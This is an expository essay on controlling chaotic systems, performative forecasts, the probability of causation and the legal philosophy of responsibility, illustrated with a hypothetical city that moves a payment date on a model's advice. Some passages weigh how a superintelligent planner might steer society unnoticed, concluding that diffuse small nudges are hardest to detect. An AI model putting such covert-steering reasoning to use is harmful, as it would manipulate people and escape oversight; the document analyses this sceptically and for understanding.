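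The standard method for controlling a chaotic system comes from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat forever if it followed them exactly. These patterns are unstable, so the slightest error carries the system away from them. The method keeps it on one of them by making small adjustments:

1. The controller records the system's behaviour for long enough to find some of these patterns, and picks the most useful one. The controller does not need to know the system's equations.
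2. The controller waits until the system happens to come close to that pattern.
3. The controller measures how far off the system is and changes one setting slightly, so that the system moves back towards the pattern.
4. At the next pass the controller measures again and makes a new adjustment.

A calculation shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose a quantity *x* becomes 3.8*x*(1 − *x*) at each time step, a rule that produces chaos. If *x* is exactly 2.8/3.8, or about 0.737, it stays there. If it is 0.01 too high, it will be about 0.018 too low at the next time step, and the error keeps growing. A controller who notices the first error can raise the multiplier from 3.8 to about 3.893 for one time step, which leaves an error of less than 0.001. If the controller then makes no more corrections, the error passes 0.01 again within five time steps.

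*Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) applies the method at this very point to stabilise a theoretical model of business cycles. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists physical systems that researchers have controlled in this way in experiments, including a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser and a chemical reaction. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used small pushes to bring a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state, even with some noise, but their procedure was for systems that a single variable roughly describes.

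The method has limits that would matter in a society. Ott and colleagues show that the smaller the permitted adjustments, the longer the average wait before the system comes close enough to the desired pattern for control to begin. Occasional random shocks knock the system off that pattern for a while, and frequent shocks make the method useless. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds that corrections must arrive before the errors have grown large, and that the controller must be able to influence whatever the disturbances affect.

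In a society, other people are also trying to control what happens. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), which introduces the AI Impacts investigation, points out that people who observe and react more quickly than a planner can cancel out the effect of the planner's action without being especially intelligent. For example, if the planner's first act makes a rival candidate less popular, the rival's campaign will notice and respond.

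Some forms of control need no measurement. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright. But the vibration has to continue to keep the pendulum up. Control over a long period takes continued action, whether or not the controller measures anything. A planner who steered a society this way would leave a series of messages, payments or policy changes, and probably also records of the data used to time them. Each of these would give someone a chance to notice the steering.

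### How far societies resemble chaotic systems

Nobody knows how chaotic societies are. Some models in economics and social psychology are chaotic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a chaotic model of an economy does not prove that the economy is chaotic. AI Impacts finds the clearest evidence in traffic, whose flow can vary chaotically. The evidence from financial markets is weaker, because so many things affect prices that researchers struggle to tell chaos from noise, and because traders remove any pattern they find by trading on it.

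Small differences can have large effects even without chaos. The best-known demonstration is the Music Lab experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

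The eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, yet different songs became hits in each. One song, "Lockdown", came first in one world and 40th in another. When the website ranked the songs by downloads, which made earlier visitors' choices more prominent, the gap between hits and flops was larger and the worlds differed more from each other. A planner who knew everything about the songs and the audience could not have predicted from that which song would win in a given world.

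A planner could still have improved a song's chances with a few early downloads. A similar effect occurs in an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so whichever colour is ahead tends to gain more. The final share of red is unpredictable, since every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. But adding one red ball before the first draw raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50% to 75%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, an extra red ball makes little difference.

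This example is the strongest support for the worry about trivial acts. One ball is large compared with an urn that holds only two, so the limit on nudges does not rule out a big effect. A planner who buys the first ten copies of a book or writes its first reviews might have a similar advantage, but the planner has to act early and can only improve the odds.

Other regularities make societies easier to predict. In Music Lab, the songs that visitors judged best without seeing download counts rarely did badly, and those they judged worst rarely did well. Salganik and Watts later tried to overturn this pattern by showing visitors false counts that put the least popular songs at the top. Many of the songs kept some of their false popularity, but the very best recovered over time.

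A poker player who replied to Friedman similarly argues that a reflection from someone's watch might distract a dealer and change every hand for the rest of the night, but the better players will still usually win over many hands. A planner who wants a particular player to win would do better to teach that player to play well than to flash a watch at the dealer. Friedman agrees that a very intelligent system could predict broad trends, but doubts that this would let it influence the future much.

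Heninger and Johnson accept that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A planner who relies on a stable social pattern takes the risk that it will not last.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts about them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely.

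In a variant of the city's case, suppose the city publishes a forecast of loan defaults, and lenders who expect more defaults charge more, so that the actual default rate is 2% plus half the forecast rate. If the city forecasts 3%, the result is 3.5%. If it corrects its forecast to 3.5%, the result is 3.75%. If it keeps correcting this way, its forecasts will approach 4%, the only forecast that comes true.

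Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable, because data gathered after its publication give the forecaster no reason to change it. They prove that repeated updating leads to a stable forecast if, among other conditions, people do not react too strongly. In this example, the default rate has to move by less than one point for each one-point change in the forecast. With a stronger reaction, each correction could make the next forecast worse.

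If a planner ignores performative effects, the forecast is wrong as soon as lenders read it, but a planner who understands these effects can use them to lower the default rate. If the city publishes a forecast of 2%, the default rate will be 3%. The forecast is wrong, but 1,000 fewer of the 100,000 households default than if the city had published the accurate forecast of 4%. Publishing the forecast has become an intervention, though it looks like routine information. This would probably not work for long, since lenders would stop trusting forecasts that were repeatedly too low.

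Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If the system predicts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so a test of the system's accuracy would not reveal that the choice of forecast had determined whether the bank failed.

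### Three kinds of plan

A planner who relies on one small act to produce a distant outcome is unlikely to succeed. The exceptions are acts that are large compared with what the planner does not know, such as an early push to something that spreads by imitation. If a wrong number did lead to a poisoning years later, it would be far more likely that this happened by accident than that someone planned it.

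Repeated acts with feedback are more feasible because the planner can correct mistakes, but they are also easier to discover. If a plan needs 20 corrections and each has an independent 5% chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A single correction may look innocent even to someone who notices it, so an investigator might need to see several to recognize the pattern.

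A planner can also influence an outcome through many small direct effects, which are much harder to detect. Suppose a campaign sends a message to a million voters, and each has a one in a thousand chance of changing their vote because of it. If the voters respond independently, about 1,000 will change their votes, and chance will rarely move the total by more than about 60. The planner does not need to predict what any particular voter will do or foresee a long chain of events. The voters may not know whether the message changed their minds, and measuring an effect this small takes a very large trial.

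Moving the payment date is a plan of this kind. Any effect it had on the average household's risk of eviction or default was small. A household that defaulted would know that the date had moved, but not whether it would have defaulted if it hadn't.

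## Tracing an outcome back to the intervention that caused it

A household that defaulted after the city moved the payment date might want to know whether the new date caused the default, why the city moved it, and who made the decision. Traceability is the degree to which anyone can answer these questions, and a city may be able to answer any two of them but not the third.

If the city kept the model's full output and the official's signed approval, the purpose and the decision-maker are clear. But interest rates also rose that year, and nobody can tell how many households would have defaulted under the old date, so the city can't establish a causal link between the new date and the defaults.

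Or suppose dozens of cities drew lots to decide which would move the date, so there is good evidence of how the change affected defaults. The official's name is on file, but the contractor has since replaced the model, and nobody kept the list of options or their scores. The city therefore cannot establish why it chose the date, or even whether it knew of the forecast about lenders when it did.

Records of who made the decisions can also be missing. The evidence about defaults may be good and the model's output complete, but the system put the new date into effect automatically, under a permission somebody set up years earlier from a shared account. Nobody can establish who gave the permission or who wrote the objective.

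Better records would have preserved the reason and the names, but not the causal link. That link depends on what the household would have done under the old date, which never happened, so no one could have recorded it.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians distinguish between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, illustrate the difference with a patient called Ann. Before Ann takes a drug, she can ask what will happen if she does or does not take it. This question is about the effects of a cause, and she can compare her options using only the death rates of similar patients with and without the drug. Once Ann has taken the drug and died, a court may ask whether the drug killed her. That question is about the cause of an effect, and the two death rates are not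 enough to answer it.

Very different patterns of individual effects can produce the same overall rates of an outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. The medicine may make two in three children healthy and the third ill, so that every healthy child who took it is healthy because of it. Or it may help one child in three and do nothing for the others, so that half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. A trial would produce the same two rates in both cases, however many children took part.

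Vivalt's study and others like it test AI forecasts of the effects of causes. A model could predict every average effect in those trials perfectly without showing which participants an intervention had helped or harmed.

### The probability of causation

A common way to decide whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the act. The answer is often uncertain, so it can be expressed as the probability of causation, which is the probability that an outcome that followed an act would not have happened without it.

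In symbols, let X = 1 mean that someone took the action. Let Y(1) stand for what happens to a person with the action and Y(0) for what happens without it, where 1 means that the outcome occurs and 0 that it does not. Then

PC = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y(1) = 1).

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity and prove how narrowly different kinds of data can confine it. For a randomised trial, the limits follow from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of people who would suffer the outcome with or without the action, *h* the share who would suffer it only with the action, and *b* the share who would suffer it only without, because the action protects them. The trial measures two rates:

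- with the action, p₁ = *a* + *h*
- without the action, p₀ = *a* + *b*

Subtracting one from the other gives *h* = p₁ − p₀ + *b*. The trial does not reveal *b*, but *b* cannot be negative, so *h* is at least p₁ − p₀. Among people who suffered the outcome after the action, the share who would otherwise have escaped it is *h*/p₁. Therefore

PC ≥ (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR,

where RR, the risk ratio, is p₁/p₀. There is also an upper limit. Everyone in *h* would escape the outcome without the action, so *h* cannot exceed 1 − p₀, and PC cannot exceed (1 − p₀)/p₁. When that fraction is greater than 1, as it usually is for uncommon outcomes, the upper limit is simply 100%.

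In the example Dawid and colleagues use for Ann, 30 of 100 patients die with the drug and 12 of 100 die without it. (Their text puts the difference at 28 percentage points, but the figures in their table give 18.) The risk ratio is 2.5, so the probability that the drug killed Ann is at least 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. If the drug saves nobody, the probability is exactly 60%, because the drug caused 18 of the 30 deaths. If the drug saves all 12 patients who would have died without it, it caused all 30 deaths and the probability is 100%.

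The calculation assumes that Ann resembles the patients in the trial and that whether she took the drug was unrelated to how she would respond to it. Tian and Pearl complain that people who report 1 − 1/RR as the share of cases attributable to an exposure rarely state such assumptions, or the further assumption that the exposure protects nobody. Without the assumption of no protection, the figure is only a minimum. Courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as a criterion because it guarantees a probability above 50%, but the probability can also exceed 50% when the ratio is below 2.

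### One household's default

Suppose for now that the default rate would have stayed at 3.0% without the new date. The risk ratio is then 4.5/3.0, or 1.5. For a household that defaulted, the probability that the new date was the cause lies between one third and one.

The range is wide because the new date may also have prevented some defaults. A household that receives its money just before rent is due may no longer need a loan to cover it. Each row of this table is consistent with 3,000 defaults under the old date and 4,500 under the new one.

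| Defaults the new date prevented | Defaults it caused | Probability of causation for a household that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 3,500 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 4,500 | 100% |

The city might therefore know for certain that its decision added 1,500 defaults but be unable to identify any household it harmed. Even a perfect forecast of both default rates would not help identify them, because the rates are the same in every row.

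Identifying the households that benefited is harder still. Evictions fell from 4% to 3%, so 97% of households kept their homes under the new date, compared with 96% under the old one. By the same formulas, the probability that a household which kept its home would otherwise have lost it is between 1% and 4%, so a household that credits the new date is almost certainly mistaken. The probability that the new date caused a given household's default is higher, at least one in three, and the people it may have harmed are also the most likely to come forward about the policy.

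A social model that simulates each household can run the same household through the year under either date, but the city could compare only one of the two results with reality. Whether a default in the model is due to the new date may also depend on a programming choice. Suppose every household has a 3% chance of default under the old date and a 4.5% chance under the new one, and a random number determines each outcome. If the model uses the same number for a household in both runs, one third of the households that default under the new date would not have defaulted under the old one. If it draws a fresh number for the second run, that share is 97%, because each household has only a 3% chance of defaulting under the old date. Both versions reproduce the default rates exactly, so no trial could show which is right.

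### What further evidence can show

Breaking the rates down by group can narrow the range. Suppose half of the city's households already had a loan when the date moved, and the new date would cut their default rate from 6% to 3%. The other half had no loan, and their rate would rise from zero to 6%. The overall rates are still 3.0% and 4.5%, but the new date must have caused all 3,000 defaults in the second group, and the city could name those households. If a household defaulted and nobody recorded its group, the probability that the new date caused the default is at least two thirds instead of one third, though real groups seldom divide this cleanly.

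*Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) uses a breakdown by sex to refute a manufacturer's claim that its drug helps patients recover. Of the 464 patients who chose to take the drug, 68% recovered, compared with 54% of the 236 who did not. The drug looks helpful only because men were more likely both to take it and to recover. Of the 116 men who did not take it, 114 recovered, so only about 6 of the 354 men who took it could owe their recovery to the drug. Only one woman who took it recovered. The drug therefore caused at most about 7 of the 314 recoveries among those who took it, provided that nothing besides sex influenced both the choice of treatment and recovery.

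Data on what people choose for themselves can also add to what a trial shows. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, a trial has found that 12% of people die without the drug. Outside the trial, half of the people choose to take the drug, and those who decline it and die make up 12% of the whole population. These are all the deaths that would occur if nobody took the drug, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The drug must therefore have caused every death among those who took it, including Ann's. The city might have had data of this kind if it had let households pick their own payment date instead of moving the date for everyone.

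Evidence about what happened between the action and the outcome works differently. The original example does not specify an intermediate step, so suppose Ann's drug can kill only by causing a blood clot. In the trial, 25% of patients on the drug had a clot, compared with 2.5% of the others. The death rate was 90% among patients with a clot and 10% among those without one. These figures reproduce the overall death rates of 30% with the drug and 12% without it.

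Of the patients who died on the drug, 75% had a clot. The drug may have caused all of these deaths, but it could have caused hardly any of the others. This lowers the upper limit on the probability that the drug killed Ann from 100% to 76%, even if nobody checked her for a clot. The lower limit remains 60%. The upper limit is slightly above 75% because the figures do not exclude the odd possibility that the drug prevented clots in a few people who could have survived only with one. The result depends on two assumptions, that the drug can kill only by causing a clot and that no hidden factor affects more than one step.

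If an examination of Ann found no clot, the probability of causation would fall to about 3% at most. If it found one, the probability would be between 80% and 100%. More generally, Dawid and colleagues proved in 2019 that evidence about the steps in a causal chain can sometimes reduce the probability of causation to zero but cannot in general raise it to 100%. Their example of the children's medicine starts with a lower limit of 50%. If the effect passes through a long chain of similar steps and an investigator confirms every one, the limit rises only to 58%. Evidence about the chain can raise it to about 67% at most, because one child in three would have been healthy without the medicine.

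An inquiry in the city might find a memo in which a lender says it changed its terms because of the new payment date. The memo would establish one link in the chain, but the household might have borrowed on the old terms too, or might have missed its repayments on any terms. If there are five links and each independently has a 90% chance of having made the difference, there is a 59% chance that all five did. Evidence that would clear the city is easier to imagine. If the new date could cause a default only by leading a household to take out a new loan, it did not cause the default of a household that last borrowed before the change.

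Amounts of money are harder to attribute to an intervention than defaults. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, ask how likely it is that a person whose loss exceeded one threshold would otherwise have stayed below another. Suppose 6% of households owe at least $3,000 under the new date. Under the old one, 4% would have owed that much and 10% would have owed at least $1,000. If the new date never reduces anyone's debt, the probability that a household owing $3,000 or more would have owed less than that under the old date is exactly one third. The probability that it would have owed less than $1,000 can only be narrowed to a range from zero to one third.

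### No comparison, several causes, long delays

The range from one third to 100% depends on the assumption that 3.0% of households would have defaulted under the old date. The city does not know this, because every household switched at once. If a weaker economy would have raised defaults to 3.6% anyway, the risk ratio is 1.25 and the lower limit falls to 20%. If defaults would otherwise have dropped to 2.0%, the lower limit is 56%. A holdout group of randomly chosen households kept on the old date could have helped the city estimate the missing rate, but it would not have captured the effect of lenders changing their terms for everyone.

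Other cities that kept their old date are an imperfect substitute, since they may differ in ways that affect defaults. Tian and Pearl show that without an experiment or some assumption about such differences, data on who experienced an intervention and who suffered the outcome are consistent with any probability of causation from zero to 100%.

Tracing is also difficult when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, 1,000 households might take out a loan because of the new date and also face a steep rent increase, when either the loan or the increase would be enough to make them default. Removing only the new date or only the rent increase would not prevent the defaults. Under the but-for test, neither the city nor the landlords would therefore count as a cause, although the households would not have defaulted if neither had acted.

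Even a perfect trial of the payment date would miss these 1,000 defaults, because they would occur in both groups. Porter and colleagues propose a test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Under this test, both the date and the rent increase are causes. The test suits such cases better, but investigators can't apply it just by comparing default rates, because they would have to know how each default came about.

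Delay weakens the evidence even when the total harm stays the same. If the 1,500 extra defaults all occur in the first year, they add to 3,000 others, and the lower limit is one third. If they are spread evenly over five years, each year has 300 extra defaults on top of 3,000, so the risk ratio is 1.1 and the lower limit is 9%. Over five years, households also move away, lenders change their terms for other reasons, and records disappear.

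The answer can also change with the period the question covers. A household that the new date pushed into default in March might otherwise have defaulted in October. In that case, the date affected whether the household had defaulted by the summer, but not whether it had defaulted by December. An inquiry that looks only at December would find that the date made no difference, though the household lost seven months in which it might have found help.

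### When almost any earlier event passes the test

The but-for test is too strict when an outcome is overdetermined, and too lenient when small disturbances grow, as in the example of the doubling dial, because many trivial events then made a difference to what happened later. For example, a wrong-number call delays someone by a minute, that person misses a bus, and after enough steps different people fall ill, lose their jobs or meet a persuasive lender.

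Suppose, as an extreme case, that a wrong-number call eventually re-randomizes whether each household in the city defaults. Each still has a 3% chance of default, and 3,000 still default on average, but they are mostly different households. For any household that did default, the probability that it would have avoided default without the call is 97%. That is nearly three times the minimum probability for the payment date, although the call did not increase the expected number of defaults.

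The but-for test alone therefore cannot identify which of countless earlier events deserve attention. A natural addition is to ask whether the act made outcomes of this kind more likely. This excludes the call, which has a risk ratio of 1, but keeps the new payment date, which has a ratio of 1.5. Raising the risk is not enough on its own either, because up to two thirds of the households that defaulted under the new date might have done so anyway.

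Whether an act raised a risk also depends on whose information the probabilities reflect. The AI in Friedman's story could calculate where its call to Tbilisi would lead, so given its information, the call raised the chance of a poisoning from almost nothing to near certainty. Given an investigator's ordinary information, the call did not raise the chance at all. An inquiry that relied on ordinary risk ratios would therefore miss a planner who could aim trivial acts at distant outcomes. The limits on prediction make such a planner implausible, so in practice the added condition will exclude mostly accidents.

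### Seeding a hurricane

Governments faced this problem long before anyone used AI to select interventions. In 1961 the United States began experiments to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds from aircraft, and in 1962 it set up Project Stormfury to continue them. According to *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* (Klima, Morgan and colleagues, 2011), the project ended in 1983 because the method was not viable and had produced no statistically significant results. Researchers had therefore not established even the average effect of seeding after two decades of experiments.

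In 1972 Howard, Matheson and North published an analysis in *Science* of whether to seed a hurricane that threatens a coast. They compared expected property damage with and without seeding, for different probabilities that seeding would reduce the storm's peak winds. The range of damage they considered had a 5% upper bound of about $250 million in 1969 dollars. According to Klima and colleagues, Howard, Matheson and North also concluded that seeding would place a "great responsibility" on policymakers. A hurricane is a random natural event, but once a government has seeded it, people can ask whether the government is responsible for what the storm does and whether it must pay.

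A government could face these questions even if the intervention worked. A newer proposal would use pumps to cool the sea surface in a storm's path. Klima and colleagues modelled this on 27 variants of a storm like Hurricane Andrew. A strong hurricane that spent an hour and a half over water cooled by 1°C would lose about 7% of its wind speed. Natural changes in wind speed are larger than that, so a storm could grow stronger despite the pumps.

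Suppose that 20% of untreated storms grow stronger before they reach land, and that treatment reduces this to 10%. If a treated storm grows stronger, the formulas give a range of zero to 100% for the probability that treatment caused it. Even if the officials proved that their programme halves the risk, they could not prove that it did not cause this disaster. They could rule that out only by assuming that treatment never strengthens a storm, which data on averages cannot confirm.

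This uncertainty can change the decision. If treatment lowers the expected damage from $100 million to $80 million, a government that cares only about damage will treat the storm as long as treatment costs less than $20 million. But suppose treatment is free and officials expect blame whenever a treated storm grows stronger, which happens one time in ten. If they consider that blame worse than $200 million in damage, they will leave the storm alone, and the coast will suffer $20 million more damage on average.

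The official in the invented city had a similar incentive to do nothing. If evictions would have stayed at 4.0% under the old date, keeping that date would have caused at least 1,000 households to lose their homes, and probably none of them would have thought to ask the official why.

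## Outcomes that come about through other people's free choices

Moving the payment date did not by itself make any household default. Lenders had to change their terms, and households had to accept them. A city that wanted to disown the extra defaults could argue as follows:

1. The city only changed the circumstances in which other people made decisions.
2. The lenders chose their new terms freely, and the households chose freely to borrow.
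3. A free choice by someone else breaks the chain between an earlier act and its outcome.
4. The city is therefore not responsible for the defaults.

A household that borrowed because it could not otherwise buy food might dispute that it chose freely. If it did choose freely, the argument still depends on the claim that free choices break the chain of causation. The new date was a cause, since the lenders would have kept their old terms without it. The claim must therefore be that the city's contribution no longer counts when people decide who is accountable for the result.

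If that were true without exception, it would clear the lenders too, because the households made the last free choice before the defaults. Each household would be solely responsible for its own default, even if a lender had designed the loan expecting many borrowers to fail.

### When a later choice breaks the chain

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the claim its best-known form in Causation in the Law (1959, revised 1985). They held that a later act breaks the causal connection between an earlier event and an outcome if the act is free, deliberate and informed, and if the person means to exploit the situation the event created. Lawyers call this an intervening act. An act done in a panic or under a legal or moral obligation is not free in this sense.

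Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, discusses an example from Hart and Honoré. Someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the stranger caused the fire, but that the smoker would have caused it if a light breeze had revived the flames instead. When psychologists tested versions of this story, participants also gave more causal weight to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind.

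The lenders resemble the stranger in some ways. They knew about the new date, thought about it and took advantage of it, though they did not want anyone to default. In their first edition, Hart and Honoré required the later person to intend the actual consequence, so the lenders' choice would not have broken the chain. In the second edition they called this requirement a mistake and said it was enough for the person to treat the situation as an opportunity, which the lenders arguably did.

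But Hart and Honoré were describing how ordinary people and judges pick out causes. As Summers points out, they left open whether the law should follow common sense, so the city still needs a reason why someone else's free choice should clear it of responsibility.

What people call "the cause" can also depend on who broke a rule. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none when she needs one. Both usually take pens, but only assistants are allowed to. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. If the lenders had broken a lending rule, people would probably be quicker to call them the cause of the defaults, even though the city's contribution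 would be the same.

### Choices that leave the chain intact

A person's choice does not break the chain of causation if they lacked crucial information. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) retells an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, a person who unknowingly carries out another's crime.

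The lenders could not easily make the same excuse, because they could estimate how many borrowers would fail to repay even if they did not know why the city had moved the date. An innocent agent must be unaware of what makes their own act wrong, not just of somebody else's larger plan. The households have a better case, because none of them saw the model's forecast about lenders, so their decisions to borrow were less informed than they could have been.

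The person who acted first may also have had a duty to guard against the later act. In the Dorset Yacht case (1970), young offenders in government custody damaged yachts during an outing to the coast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that such behaviour may well not break the causal chain because it is rather predictable. The government also had a duty to supervise the offenders. The city did not have custody of the lenders, but it would be in a similar position if it licensed them and had a duty to protect borrowers.

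The encyclopedia entry suggests that someone who gives others a reason to act bears more of the risk of what they do than someone who only gives them an opportunity. A burglar is unlikely to be responsible if the police officer who investigates the burglary steals the victim's wallet. Someone who stabs a person is more likely to remain responsible if a doctor then treats the wound badly, because the stabbing gave the doctor a reason to act. The new date gave lenders a reason to change the old loan terms if it made those terms unprofitable, but only an opportunity if it just made it easier to sell loans that households could not afford.

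The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that the more expectable a later act is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation, whether or not the act was free. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, applies his approach to the English case of Wallace. A woman threw acid over her former lover, which left him in constant pain. Many months later, after doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and doctors ended his life.

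His decision was informed and carefully considered, so under Hart and Honoré's formula she might seem not to have caused his death. Feinberg would also ask how much pressure it took to produce the decision. He had tried to stay alive until he lost all hope of recovery, and the article concludes that his choice clearly did not break the chain of causation. The jury was not persuaded that she had caused his death, and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

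Feinberg's test counts against the city, because lenders regularly adjust their terms when their customers' circumstances change, and the model had predicted that they would.

Courts do not generally treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, although the city also seems to assume that any part the lenders bear is no longer its own. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes a case in which a gunman used a hostage as a shield and a police officer shot and killed the hostage. The gunman was still responsible for the death, and the police were also liable for negligence because the officer's shot was careless. According to the encyclopedia entry, the common law normally treats everyone who made a substantial causal contribution as fully causally responsible, and each may have to pay all the damages.

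### Diana and Ernie

In Free Will and Luck (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She knows enough about both to predict everything that will happen. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she creates a fertilised egg that will grow into a sane and self-controlled man named Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie will think carefully, judge that a certain act is best and do it, which will bring about the event.

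Mele uses the story to test compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic universe. His zygote argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie does not differ significantly from anyone else who grows from a zygote in a deterministic universe.
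3. Determinism therefore rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not endorse this conclusion, because he is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, begins instead with an ordinary couple whose contraception fails. Their son, also called Ernie, grows up in a deterministic universe and performs the same act thirty years later. A compatibilist will say he is responsible for it. It seems absurd that his responsibility could depend on whether his parents had wanted a child, or even had hoped he would do exactly this. Fischer sees no reason why Diana's intentions should matter either. He admits that someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and calls the result a stalemate.

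*Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects the argument's claim that Ernie is relevantly like everyone else. Mickelson argues that Ernie lacks free will because of luck in how he came to be the person he is, not because of determinism.

The important question for the city's argument is whether Diana is responsible. Suppose the event is a murder and Diana was free to leave the zygote alone. If Ernie is not responsible, he made no free choice that could break the causal chain from her act to the murder, and she used him much like a machine. If he is responsible, Diana still wanted the victim dead, knew how to bring it about and did so. His choice does not clear her in either case. She could escape blame if she were not free herself, but Ernie's choice would not be the reason.

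There is also no obvious reason they could not both be fully responsible. If Ernie is to blame, it is because he knowingly killed someone for his own reasons. Diana is to blame because she arranged the killing. A fact that makes one of them more blameworthy does not automatically make the other less so.

Derk Pereboom's manipulation cases approach the same problem in steps. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe four versions of a man called Professor Plum, who decides to kill someone called White:

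- Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
- His manipulators programmed him in advance to behave this way.
- He grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
- He is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom argues that no step in this series changes whether Plum is responsible, so if he is not responsible when neuroscientists press the button, he is also not responsible when nobody has manipulated him.

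Some compatibilists accept that Plum is responsible even when neuroscientists manipulate him. Harry Frankfurt held that the origin of the conditions that lead a person to act does not affect how freely they act. Michael McKenna takes the cases in reverse order, starting with the ordinary Plum. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and should therefore be undecided about the manipulated Plum too. Others say that manipulation reduces responsibility without removing it, or that it matters because it bypasses a person's own capacities. The reply about bypassing does not help with Ernie, because he had no capacities to bypass when Diana created him.

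De Marco and Cyr also report a suspicion that people excuse the victim of manipulation because they are focused on blaming the manipulator. One way to test this is to imagine a case with no manipulator, in which a freak electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman's values overnight and she then kills her neighbour. Anyone who still excuses her must have another reason for doing so.

The selfish society is the case closest to public policy. A government that gradually changed what people valued would raise similar questions about whether their later choices were their own. With the new payment date, households received their money at a different time but judged the loans by the values they already had.

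### Wanting, foreseeing and failing to foresee

Diana both wanted Ernie to act as he did and knew that he would. Human planners may want other people to make a choice without being sure they will, or expect them to make one that the planners do not want.

Suppose an official moves the payment date because he owns shares in a lender and hopes that households will borrow more and fall behind on expensive loans. He cannot defend himself by saying that the lenders and households chose freely, because he was relying on their choices. Criminal lawyers say that intended consequences are never too remote, meaning that someone who aimed at a result is not excused because it came about in an unexpected way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains this rule on the ground that unforeseeable harm gives people no reason to avoid an act, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for it. But someone who is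 trying to bring about a prohibited result already has a reason to stop, however unlikely they are to succeed.

The article limits this argument to results that are a crime to bring about, and causing loan defaults is normally not a crime. But the official has just as clear a moral reason not to try to push households into default. The argument also requires more than a wish. A man who suggests a cruise to his uncle, hoping the ship will sink, is not seriously engaged in a plan to kill him.

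Suppose the city reads the forecast about lenders, regrets it and moves the date anyway to prevent evictions. It cannot claim that the defaults surprised it, but it may have a justification if a default is less than two-thirds as bad as an eviction. The city would still have to explain why it did not warn households about the loans or look for an option with fewer defaults. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect hold that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. Critics reply that the lack of intent does not make households that default any better off.

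An official who read only the summary did not want the defaults or accept them in exchange for fewer evictions. If somebody could have foreseen the lenders' response, any blame is for failing to find out and depends on what the official ought to have known. If nobody could have foreseen it, the defaults were not a reason for anyone to keep the old date.

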